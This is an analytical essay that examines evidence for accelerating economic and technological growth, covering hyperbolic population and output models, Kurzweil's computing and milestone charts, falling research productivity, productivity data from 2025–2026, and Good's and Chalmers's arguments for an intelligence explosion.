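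The hyperbola has some support from standard economics. In the usual growth model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, technology improves at a fixed rate that nothing in the economy can change, and this keeps growth steady. Roodman showed that growth can accelerate when people can also invest in technology. For example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment raises all four to two units. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is now 4. With four times as much to invest, each of the four grows by four units in the next generation, from 2 to 6. They have tripled, so output rises ninefold, to 36, and the multiple keeps rising in later generations.

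Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, because inventions take time to spread. When he added to his model natural resources that growth uses up, output collapsed instead of exploding. He takes the infinity as a sign that long-run growth is unstable and that output could rise or fall sharply.

### How good are the ancient data?

All these curves depend on figures for periods that left few or no records. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. He concluded that growth certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but found almost no evidence that this rise continued an older trend. It could equally have been a single transition between two periods of steady growth.

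A modest change to one population estimate removes the acceleration before 1500. In Kremer's figures, the population rose from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so growth sped up from about 0.037% a year in the first period to 0.061% in the second. But if the true figure for AD 1 was 230 million, growth was the same in both. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who defends the smooth curve, thought it quite plausible that estimates for AD 1 are off by a factor of two or more.

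Garfinkel also estimated how strongly the growth rate depended on population before 1700. In his equation, the growth rate is proportional to population raised to some power. A power of 0 gives exponential growth, and a power of 1 gives Kremer's hyperbola. He estimated the power at between about −0.2 and 0.5, which excludes Kremer's hyperbola but not exponential growth.

Roodman replied in the comments on Garfinkel's essay that the power does not have to be 1. Any power above 0 still makes the curve reach infinity on a finite date, and his own estimate for world output is 0.55. This is a good answer to the claim that Garfinkel had refuted hyperbolic growth, but it does not show that growth was hyperbolic, because a range that includes both 0 and 0.5 is too wide to tell.

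Christiano made a different argument for the smooth curve. A series of separate exponentials has more adjustable numbers, so it ought to fit much better, yet it fits worst after 1500, where the data are best. Growth in that period rose over several centuries instead of jumping from one steady rate to another. Garfinkel answered that a transition between two kinds of economy could easily take a few centuries and need not follow a neat formula. Potatoes and maize from the Americas also boosted the Old World's population for reasons that had little to do with its existing size. Holden Karnofsky had relied on the accelerating pattern in his writing about AI, but in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* he calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit for that pattern.

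Garfinkel seems right that the ancient data are weak evidence. The one well-documented acceleration ran from about 1500 to the 1960s, and both sides can explain it. But the view that growth came in separate jumps offers limited reassurance about the future. Roodman pointed out that in Hanson's model, if each mode grows a hundred times faster than the last and ends after a similar amount of growth, the modes get shorter and shorter, so they too converge on a particular date. Ruling out another jump requires assuming that the Industrial Revolution was the last one, which economic history can't establish.

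### Why the loop may have broken

The time the world economy took to double had been shrinking on a trend that would have reached zero in the early twenty-first century, but it stopped shrinking around 1960. Scott Alexander's blog post *1960* (2019) proposes an explanation. For most of history, Alexander argues, wealth bought food, food supported more people, and some of those people invented things that created more wealth. Then families stopped growing with their incomes. Wealth went instead into machines, which could replace farm workers but, because "tractors can't invent things", could not replace inventors.

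World population grew faster than the doomsday formula predicted throughout the 1960s, contrary to Alexander's claim that it left its hyperbolic path in 1961. Falling fertility after 1960 also cannot explain why economic growth stopped accelerating around 1960, because people born in 1965 would not have become inventors until about 1990.

Alexander's argument works better for the few rich countries that produce most new technology, where population growth slowed earlier. Even there, a growing share of people went into research, which partly offset the slower population growth, while discoveries became harder to make. The loop seems to have weakened gradually rather than broken in a single year.

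AI could strengthen the link between wealth and research again. If AI systems can do research, more money can once more produce more researchers, and faster than it could through larger families, because children take about twenty years to grow up. Alexander argued that such systems would not have to be much smarter than people, as long as spending more on computers produced proportionally more research. Growth would then be hyperbolic until it met some other limit. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* reaches a similar result from economic models. When machines can replace workers very effectively, the models typically predict explosive growth, because capital produces output that pays for more capital.

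Kremer's work gives some reason to think that accelerating progress requires more researchers, whether human or AI. He considered whether technology could speed up regardless of population because each invention makes the next ones easier. To produce the historical pattern, technology would then have to grow eight times as fast each time it doubled. It had roughly doubled since the Second World War, but its growth had not sped up. If the loop does need a growing number of minds, AI could provide them while the human population levels off.

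Two things could still prevent this. AI might take over most research tasks but not all, so that the work left to people limits the speed of progress. A drug company with a million AI chemists would still have to wait for patients to finish its trials. Or the difficulty of making discoveries might grow faster than the number of AI researchers. Both possibilities depend on what AI can do in research now and in the next few years, so better estimates of the population in AD 1 would not help predict either one.

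## Kurzweil's law and the charts of historical milestones

Kurzweil's forecast relies on two sets of charts, which he treats as examples of a single law. One set tracks how much computing a dollar buys, which engineers can measure. The other tracks the gaps between major events since the formation of the Milky Way, and these gaps depend on who chooses the events.

### The law of accelerating returns

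Kurzweil presented the law in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and gave its fullest early statement in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001). His argument starts with a feedback loop in which engineers use the best existing tools to make the next ones, so each generation of technology arrives sooner than the last. A technology that becomes cheaper and more useful also attracts more money, which speeds it up further. Any particular method, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve, and the pressure to replace it grows as it eventually reaches its limits. His example in Edge's *One Half an Argument* is the vacuum tube. When engineers could no longer shrink tubes and still keep the vacuum inside them, transistors took over and began their own S-curve.

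So far this resembles the theorem of Ge and colleagues, in which successive S-curves add up to something that looks exponential. But Kurzweil also claims that new paradigms arrive ever faster, with the rate doubling every decade. He concludes that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. That total is right only if progress throughout each decade runs at the pace reached at its end. If the pace doubles smoothly, the total is nearer 15,000.

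In the essay's small mathematical model, Kurzweil assumes that the power of computers is proportional to people's knowledge of how to build them, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the computing power in use. Together these give exponential growth at a constant rate. To make the rate rise, he adds a third assumption, that spending on computers also grows exponentially. The result is "double exponential" growth, in which the growth rate itself grows by a constant percentage, but computing power never becomes infinite at a finite date.

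In Kurzweil's model, feedback between computers and their designers produces only steady growth, and the acceleration comes from rising budgets. If budgets levelled off, the growth rate would stop rising. The model also assumes that improvements never become harder to find, which is doubtful because sustaining Moore's law has taken more and more research effort.

### Computing power per dollar

Kurzweil's best evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, showing how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. It covers five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The doubling time fell from three years to two and then to about one, which is acceleration in the strict sense. Moore's law describes only the last of the five paradigms. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019,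 with three-dimensional circuits as the likely successor.

New kinds of chip have since taken the lead, much as Kurzweil predicted. *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023) extends the chart and describes a shift from general-purpose processors to graphics chips (GPUs), and then to chips designed for neural networks. But computing power per dollar no longer doubles every year. AI Impacts reports an estimate of tenfold improvement every four years in the 1980s and 1990s. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* and *Chip performance per dollar* give more recent figures.

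| Period and hardware | Source | Doubling time (years) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910–1950, leading machines | Kurzweil | 3 | 26% |
| 1950–1966, leading machines | Kurzweil | 2 | 41% |
| 1980s and 1990s, computers | AI Impacts | 1.2 | 78% |
| About 2000, leading machines | Kurzweil | 1 | 100% |
| 2006–2021, all GPUs | Epoch AI | 2.46 | 32% |
| 2006–2021, GPUs for machine learning | Epoch AI | 2.07 | 40% |
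| 2023–2025, AI chips | Epoch AI | 1.7 | 49% |

The formula Kurzweil fitted to his series implies a doubling time of about eleven months by 2025, roughly half the actual doubling time. Growth may have picked up again in the last few years, but the rows do not measure quite the same thing. For instance, the newest figure weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it, while Kurzweil plotted only the leading machines.

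Some measures understate recent progress. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses calculations with 32-bit numbers, but AI developers now train models with shorter numbers, which chips process faster. This gain is real but has a limit, because engineers have already gone from 32 bits to as few as four.

*Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* defends Kurzweil by adding a 2023 graphics card to his chart and finding that the trend since 1900 still holds. But the chart covers more than fourteen orders of magnitude, so a card that offered a tenth of the value the trend predicts would fall below the line by less than a fourteenth of the chart's height. One such point cannot show whether growth has slowed since 2000, and the measured doubling times suggest that it has.

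### The countdown chart

The best-known milestone chart in *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), "Countdown to Singularity", plots each major event in the history of life and technology as a dot. The horizontal axis shows how long ago the event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next event. The next event came two billion years after the origin of life and fourteen years after the personal computer. With both axes logarithmic, the dots fall close to a straight line, which Kurzweil describes as continual acceleration.

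Both axes of this chart are logarithmic, so a straight line does not mean exponential growth, as it would if only the vertical axis were. When the line rises at 45 degrees, as this one roughly does, the time from each event to the next is a fixed share of the event's age. If the share is half, events happened 800, 400, 200 and 100 years ago, and so on, with infinitely many before the present. The rate of events therefore becomes infinite at whatever date the author counts back from.

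In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum pointed out that the dots on Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before the book came out. When Drum extended the line to 2005, it implied that major inventions should be arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied that nobody can validly extend such a line, because a logarithmic scale of years before the present cannot show future dates. He wrote that the chart shows only that change accelerated in the past. That is a fair answer, but it means the chart cannot support a forecast of a singularity in 2045.

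The writer Kevin Kelly went further in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, arguing that anyone who drew the chart in 1800 would have put the singularity in 1800. This is not quite true if the events stay the same. On one list that Kurzweil used, the time between the fall of Rome and the next event was 63% of the time between the fall of Rome and 2000. For the Renaissance, the figure was 58%. Measured to 1800 instead of 2000, the figures are 73% and 93%, so the line would have begun to flatten. But a person in 1800 would have chosen other events, including many recent ones that historians now leave out.

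### Poles, turning points and a peak

That list was the work of the physicist Theodore Modis, who had combined thirteen sources into 28 "canonical milestones". Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, analysed all of them except the Big Bang. He turned each gap into a rate, so that a wait of 100 years became 0.01 milestones a year, and looked for the curve that fitted best. It was a hyperbola with a pole in 2029:

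milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)^1.003

This curve accounted for 99.9% of the variation, compared with 28% for an exponential curve. Kurzweil had called the pattern exponential without noticing that his data fit a curve with a pole, a point at which the rate becomes infinite. The rounded formula gives one milestone per century around 1829 and one per millennium around AD 29.

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov had made a separate list of twenty turning points, from the origin of life to the information revolution. Fitting his list in the same way gave nearly the same curve, with a pole in 2027. Von Foerster's population formula has its pole at almost the same date, though Korotayev himself attributes much of that agreement to coincidence.

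The close fit is less impressive than it looks. The gap between a milestone and the next one can never be longer than the first milestone's age, because the next one has already happened. So in almost any list with ages running from billions of years down to decades, older milestones will tend to be followed by longer gaps. The position of the pole also depends on only a few recent events, since moving it by twenty years makes no visible difference to a milestone from ancient Greece. With the constant held at 2.054, the 1775 milestone alone gives a pole in 2032, the 1900 milestone gives 2003, and the 1950 milestone gives 2042. Panov's own method put the pole of his list in 2004.

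Korotayev's updated version, *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2025), again rejects the idea that change will become almost infinitely fast around 2029. World population growth left its hyperbola decades before the pole and then slowed. Korotayev expects the pace of milestones to do the same, and thinks the slowdown has already begun. The pole would then mark roughly when a long acceleration gives way to slower change. The analogy is reasonable, but the fitted curve is no evidence for it, because a hyperbola has no turning point.

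*Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) fits an S-curve to the milestones instead. It assumes that all milestones are equally important, and defines importance as the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one. A milestone soon followed by another must therefore have added a lot of complexity. On the fitted curve, the complexity added per milestone peaked around 1990, so later milestones should come further apart.

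An exponential fitted Modis's data about as well as his S-curve did, except at the last point, but it forecast new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the S-curve put the next two in 2033 and 2078. Modis reported that none of the exponential's five milestones had occurred. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) then added AI as a milestone and dated it to 2023, fourteen years later than the exponential's first forecast and ten years earlier than the S-curve's.

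He kept the S-curve and moved the next milestone to 2050–2052. But in his earlier list, the gap before the 1995 Internet milestone was 45 years and the gap after it was 28 years. The gaps were still shrinking, and the curve slows only in its future part.

Korotayev's hyperbola has fared no better. It implies four milestones after the Internet, in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. Modis counts only one in those years. An AI enthusiast could easily name four, and there is no rule for deciding which count is right.

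### Remembering recent events better

Perhaps milestones cluster near the present only because people remember recent events better. Modis raised this possibility himself in 2012, after someone told him that Facebook was as important as the Internet and belonged on his list. He wondered whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of either. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that people and history books give equal space to periods that double in length as they go further back. Written records are also sparser for earlier periods. According to *Figuring Out Art History* (2015), more than 100 times as many creative people make a living today as history has recorded since 1200.

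A simple example shows how this affects a milestone chart. Suppose exactly one important event has happened every year for thousands of years, so there has been no acceleration. A historian lists some of these events, and the chance of listing each one is inversely proportional to its age. The chance is 1.44% for an event from 100 years ago and 0.144% for one from 1,000 years ago. On average, the historian then lists one event from each period in the table. For simplicity, each listed event is placed in the middle of its period.

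| Period (years ago) | Events that happened | Average chance of listing each | Age of the listed event (years) | Wait until the next listed event (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200–6,400 | 3,200 | 1 in 3,200 | 4,800 | 2,400 |
| 1,600–3,200 | 1,600 | 1 in 1,600 | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| 800–1,600 | 800 | 1 in 800 | 1,200 | 600 |
| 400–800 | 400 | 1 in 400 | 600 | 300 |
| 200–400 | 200 | 1 in 200 | 300 | 150 |
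| 100–200 | 100 | 1 in 100 | 150 | 75 |

Every wait is half the event's age, so the dots form a straight line on Kurzweil's chart. In a real draw, chance would scatter them around that line. The number of events per year is one divided by the wait, or two divided by the event's age in years. This is Korotayev's rounded formula, except that the pole is the date when the historian made the list.

The example shows that a chart of this kind would look much the same whether or not progress had accelerated. It does not show that there was no acceleration, and hardly anyone believes that a Stone Age century brought as many inventions as the twentieth.

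If memory does shape these charts, the people who draw them should tend to find poles near their own lifetimes. The American historian Henry Adams did so in 1909. His *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* divided the history of thought into phases, each lasting the square root of the number of years in the one before. A religious phase of 90,000 years led to a mechanical phase of 300, from 1600 to 1900. An electrical phase of about 17 years and a final phase of about four would then bring thought to its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted a century longer, thought would reach this limit in 2025.

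Adams's rule also depends on the unit of time. The square root of 300 years is about 17 years, but 300 years is 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, or five years.

Defenders answer that lists made by different people agree. Kurzweil combined fifteen lists, from sources including the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend. Two of the fifteen were Modis's own, so the lists were not all independent. Korotayev has a stronger case, because Modis and Panov worked without knowing of each other and had no sources in common.

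But Modis and Panov also chose largely different events. Only one milestone has essentially the same name and date on both lists. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them correspond. If the curve came from the events, the lists should contain mostly the same ones. One would expect similar spacing but different events if both authors habitually gave less space to the distant past.

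Modis's better reply is that his forecasts depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, and historians are unlikely to have forgotten anything that important from the past five centuries. This is probably true, but he also counts the printing press, the European discovery of the Americas and the scientific method as one milestone, although they span well over a century. Splitting them would shorten the gaps around 1500 and weaken the later acceleration.

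His method also widens the gaps between older milestones. For the 2025 version he collected 128 events, including 25 from ChatGPT that he checked and edited. He sorted them into time bins that are longer for older events, and took the peak of each cluster as a milestone. Two inventions a century apart can therefore become separate milestones if recent but merge into one if ancient.

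## Evidence that research and productivity are not speeding up

Whether a list of milestones shows acceleration depends on who compiles it. Economists instead use figures that companies and governments already record, such as research spending, wages and output per hour of work. These figures mostly show progress at a steady or falling rate, even though the effort put into it keeps growing.

### More researchers for the same progress

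*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, or growth per researcher. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the pay of highly educated workers, then divides the growth rate by that number to get research productivity.

Computer chips are a clear example of falling research productivity. Keeping up with Moore's law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The research effort that once increased chip density by 41% a year would therefore increase it by only about 2.3% a year today. Over four decades, research productivity halved roughly every ten years.

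They found that research productivity fell in other areas too, at different speeds. In corn breeding, it halved every 7 to 11 years, depending on how much related research they counted. In drug discovery, it halved about every 20 years. Each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one year in 2006. Among publicly traded firms, where they used growth in measures such as sales as a proxy for new ideas, research productivity fell by about 10% a year.

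Research can get harder without progress slowing, although people often cite these results as proof of a slowdown. Chips kept improving at the same percentage rate because companies hired researchers about as fast as each one became less productive. Progress slows only when hiring doesn't keep up with the fall in productivity. This happened in the American economy as a whole. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen about 23-fold while research productivity has fallen to about one forty-first of its earlier level, which together give a growth rate a little over half of what it was.

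Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the use of constant percentage growth as the benchmark for whether ideas are getting harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip doubled twenty times in forty years, an increase of about a millionfold, so each researcher now adds about 58,000 times as many transistors as in the early 1970s. By that count, ideas have become far easier to find. But the claim that progress is accelerating is about percentage growth, and on that measure better tools have not made up for harder problems. The same may be true of AI research.

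### Constant amounts instead of constant percentages

Economists usually measure technology by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given combination of labour and capital. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) found that it rises by a constant amount each year, rather than by a constant percentage as most growth theory assumes. If American productivity is set at 1 in 1947, it has gained about 0.025 every year since. The table compares this with constant growth of 2.5% a year.

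| Year | Productivity, constant amount | Growth rate, constant amount | Productivity, constant 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 1.0 | 2.5% | 1.0 |
| 1987 | 2.0 | 1.25% | 2.7 |
| 2007 | 2.5 | 1.0% | 4.4 |
| 2025 | 2.95 | 0.85% | 6.9 |

Philippon's rule implies average growth of about 1.0% a year between 1987 and 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) puts the actual figure for American businesses outside farming at 0.9%.

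Philippon used British data from 1600 to 1914 and American data from 1890 onwards. According to NYU Stern, his university, growth by constant amounts also fitted the data better than growth by constant percentages in every other country with suitable data. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, Lopez-Salido and Philippon (2026) repeated the American test with a statistical method that initially favoured constant percentages, and the data still pointed to constant amounts. Professional forecasts fitted the same pattern.

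On this evidence, productivity growth is slowing in percentage terms even though technology improves as much each year as before. Living standards can still rise by more each year because workers also get more machines and buildings to use.

But in Philippon's model, the yearly amount changed in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930, and the model does not predict when it will change again. His long-run history therefore resembles Hanson's, with separate jumps between steady periods. The steady period since 1930 is good evidence against continuous acceleration, but weaker evidence against another jump.

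In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon argues that electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and modern medicine transformed life in ways that can happen only once, so he expects no comparable jump to follow. A house, for example, needs to be connected to the water supply only once. Travel sped up from the horse to the jet airliner by 1958, and passengers have flown at about the same speed ever since. By Gordon's estimates, total factor productivity grew by 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970 and by 0.6% from 1970 to 1994. Computers and the internet raised the rate to 1.0% for a decade, after which it fell to 0.4%.

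*Draft for comment*, an essay on growth and stagnation, contrasts Gordon with the economist Tyler Cowen, who also thinks America has used up its easy gains but expects it to recover. Gordon's account explains the past slowdown well but is less convincing as a forecast, because nobody can list future inventions. An economist in 1870 could have argued just as reasonably that the steam engine and the railway were the last great inventions.

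### Counting innovations, papers and patents

The physicist Jonathan Huebner used a list of innovations, as Kurzweil did, but reached the opposite conclusion. Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, reported that the rate of innovation peaked in 1873. He fitted a curve with a ceiling, which he called the economic limit of technology, and estimated that the world had reached 85% of it and would reach 95% in 2038. According to Reason's *Creative Accounting*, his data were a list of 7,200 innovations since the Dark Ages, drawn from a history of science and technology, and American patents per person. Patents per person peaked in 1915, halved by 1985 and were back at 75% of the peak in 1999.

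Huebner divided the number of innovations by world population, which accounts for much of the decline. Population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005, so the book would have had to list more than four times as many innovations per year to keep the rate level. No historian has room for that many, or knows which recent inventions will matter. Even if the count is right, the total number of innovations can rise while the number per person falls.

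John Smart objected that innovation increasingly happens inside machines, where people don't notice it. A new car looks like a familiar product, but its design and manufacture depend on many small software improvements that no history book will list. *A dark age of Innovation?* (2005) reports that Modis took a position between Smart's and Huebner's, expecting a long, slow decline in line with his S-curve. Smart's objection is a good reason to distrust Huebner's list, but it does not show that innovation is accelerating. If hidden improvements were speeding up progress generally, they should eventually make goods much cheaper or better, and productivity figures would show at least part of the change.

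Researchers can use citations to count innovations without relying on historians' judgment. In a 2023 Nature paper, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk studied 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million American patents to find out whether new work replaces earlier work or builds on it. They reasoned that if a paper is disruptive, later researchers will cite it without citing the older papers it relied on.

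Their index for a paper is based on every work published in the following five years that cites the paper or any of its references. Each work scores +1 if it cites only the paper, −1 if it cites both the paper and any of its references, and 0 if it cites only the references. The index is the average of these scores. If six later works cite only the paper, three cite both and one cites only the references, the index is (6 − 3)/10, or 0.3. Between 1945 and 2010, the average index for papers fell by 92% in the social sciences and 100% in the physical sciences. For patents, it fell by 79% to 92% between 1980 and 2010, depending on the field.

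*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst et al., 2024) showed that much of this fall comes from missing data. If the database lists no references for a paper, every later work that cites the paper is counted as citing none of its references. Each of those works scores +1, so the paper gets the maximum index of 1. Such entries were more common among older papers. Holst and colleagues checked the original documents and found that most did have references.

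A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the true average is 0.05 in both 1950 and 2010, but the database lacks references for 40% of the 1950 papers and 5% of the 2010 papers. The measured average would then fall from 0.43 to 0.10.

Park and colleagues replied that a significant decline remains after removing these entries. They may be right about a smaller decline, but the near-total collapse in their original figures is not credible. Their study also found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents per year stayed roughly constant. If so, the growing number of ordinary papers lowered the average, and science was producing about as many breakthroughs as before with far more researchers.

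### Why cheaper computing need not speed up the economy

In a 2005 review of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, republished in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), the economist John Quiggin argued that people who work with computers see rapid progress that hardly extends to the rest of the economy. His copy of the book had taken six weeks to reach him by post from America, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a book to come by steamship. He also noted that the average American was spending more time in the car getting to work and the shops than a generation earlier.

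Whether fast progress in computing speeds up everything else depends on what Quiggin calls the elasticity of demand for computation, the percentage by which people buy more computation when its price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is exactly 1, halving the price doubles the quantity bought, and spending stays the same. In the table, an economy starts by spending $5 on computing and $95 on everything else, and the $95 never changes.

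| Elasticity | Spending on computing after the price halves once | After it halves ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $3.54 | $0.16 |
| 1 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 1.2 | $5.74 | $20.00 |

An industry's contribution to growth is roughly its share of the economy multiplied by its own rate of improvement. If computing makes up 5% of the economy and improves by 20% a year, it adds about one percentage point to growth. With an elasticity of 1, it adds the same point every year and growth does not accelerate. If the elasticity is below 1, the contribution shrinks as computing gets cheaper. Computing's share of the economy grows, pulling overall growth towards computing's own rate, only if the elasticity is above 1.

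Quiggin writes that the elasticity has been so close to 1 for decades that information technology's share of the economy has stayed broadly constant. Superintelligent AI could push it well above 1. Alternatively, AI could transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics (it proved several famous conjectures in 2026), and leave most others largely unchanged. In November 2026 he thought the second outcome slightly more plausible, but added that nobody could be sure.

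Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, built a growth model around a similar threshold. The outcome depends on how easily firms can replace workers with information technology. *Failed Singularity Model* describes a version in which the number of workers is constant and capital improves by 10% a year. Firms switch to capital readily enough that its share of income rises as it gets cheaper. Capital's improvement adds about 3 percentage points to growth when capital earns 30% of income and about 6 when it earns 60%. Growth therefore accelerates even though the pace of innovation stays constant.

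Nordhaus derived six signs that such an acceleration was under way and looked for them in economic data.

| Expected sign | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Capital goods become much cheaper | Apart from computers, their prices fell slowly |
| Capital grows relative to output | It was shrinking slightly |
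| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | It was rising by about half a percentage point a year |
| Information technology comes to dominate the capital stock | Its share was rising, but slowly |

The first four tests failed. In the last two, the trends were in the predicted direction, but at the rates he found, both would take about a century to complete.

Recent data support much the same conclusion. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that workers received 52.7% of the output of American businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Capital's share has therefore kept rising, but if labour's share fell by half a percentage point a year, it would still take about 105 years to reach zero. Hourly pay rose by only 0.7% over the year after inflation, so wages show no sign of the expected acceleration.

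### Productivity in 2025 and 2026

American productivity growth has recovered since 2019, but only to about its post-war average. The table gives yearly productivity growth in businesses outside farming, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported it in March 2026.

| Period | Output per hour | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
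| 2019–2025 | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| 2024 alone | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2025 alone | 2.2% | 0.8% |

Revised figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics put growth in output per hour slightly higher, at 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025. In the year to the third quarter of 2026 it was 2.4%, compared with an average of 2.2% since 1947. In the third quarter alone, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the highest since 2020. But the first estimate for that quarter was 3.6%, and growth in the previous quarter was 2.1%, so a single quarter is weak evidence of a trend.

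AI seems to have contributed little to the productivity recovery so far. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that the recovery's causes mostly predate generative AI, though they think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) found in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* that a few industries accounted for most of the gains since late 2022. Industries that used more AI tended to have faster productivity growth, but AI use explained little of the overall change.

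The productivity J-curve, an idea from the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, is one reason not to expect AI to show up in productivity statistics yet. To use a major new technology well, firms have to retrain staff and reorganise work, and national statistics mostly don't count this effort as investment. Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce 100 units, and the firm takes five workers off production to redesign its work around AI. Measured productivity falls by 5%, to 95 units. If the redesign succeeds and all 100 workers then produce 110 units, measured productivity rises by about 16%, although the real gain overall is 10%. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then rises, like the letter J.

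The economist Jason Furman, a former White House adviser, sees firms at every stage of this curve. Feng (2026) reports in *Has AI Really Raised Productivity?* that Furman thinks some firms have become less productive because they hired many people to work out how to use AI, most have not yet adopted it on any scale, and perhaps 10% have found ways to gain a lot from it. He expects productivity to grow by around 2.5% a year, up from 1.5%, rather than the 10% some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Even if he is right, growth would only return to about the rate of 2000–2007.

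Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at American firms for *AI, Productivity, and Work*. They found that AI use was widespread but shallow, and that measured gains were smaller than executives perceived. The J-curve would explain this gap, but a simpler explanation is that executives overestimate what AI does for them. Following the same firms for several years would help distinguish these explanations, because only the J-curve predicts that measured gains will catch up.

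The J-curve is a good reason not to draw final conclusions about AI from the figures for 2026. But it is not evidence of acceleration, and the early difficulties of adopting generative AI cannot explain why productivity grew so slowly between 2007 and 2019, before firms were using it.

### Fields that did speed up

The statistician David Donoho argued in 2023 that progress in some fields had become dramatically faster over the previous ten years because three practices had matured together, not because of machine intelligence. Researchers in these fields share their data, share their code, and compete on public challenges with an agreed score. A newcomer can download the best existing method, reproduce its result the same day, change one part and publish a better score. Donoho called this frictionless reproducibility. Machine learning adopted it most fully, and he thought outsiders mistook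 the resulting stream of improvements for a mysterious power in AI.

His explanation fits the uneven progress across fields. A machine-learning researcher can test a colleague's idea overnight, while a cancer researcher may wait years to learn whether patients live longer, even if everyone shares data freely. It also fits the weak productivity figures, since most of the economy consists of work that nobody can download and rerun.

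Donoho's explanation fits less well with what has happened since. The leading AI companies now keep the code and training data of their best models secret, which should have slowed them down if open sharing were the main cause of their progress. Yet Anthropic's Opus 4.6 could complete tasks more than twice as long as its predecessor. Donoho could answer that thousands of engineers within each company still share code, data and scores. But companies also spend far more on computing power than they did in 2023, and their AI systems now write much of the code, so good research habits are no longer the only plausible explanation.

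## The argument that AI will speed up its own development

AI companies now use their own models to write code and run experiments for the next models. This helps, but AI research may also be getting harder, as research on chips, crops and medicines has. Whether AI can keep speeding up its own development depends on which grows faster, the help from the models or the difficulty of the research.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

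I. J. Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion, because it would be better than people at designing machines. The philosopher David Chalmers spelled out the reasoning in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). If people built the ultraintelligent machine, it is among the machines people can design. As a better designer, it can design a machine more intelligent than any of those, and therefore more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor.

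Chalmers's version has three premises:

1. Within centuries, people will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Within decades of that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Within further decades, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

All three assume that no war, ban, loss of interest or other obstacle stops the work. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people, or the machines themselves, would choose not to build the next generation.

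For the first premise, he argued that the brain is itself a machine, which engineers could in principle copy. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Even a more faithful copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original, so copying brains might not lead to AI that is smarter than humans. Machine learning does not have this problem, because developers can improve the learning method or train for longer. The second premise is fairly safe because today's AI comes from machine learning.

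The third premise is the weakest. It relies on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Without it, every machine could be better than the last without causing an explosion. In his example of how the thesis could fail, one generation gains 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, for a total gain of only 21% even after infinitely many generations. If every generation gained 10%, the 49th would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point.

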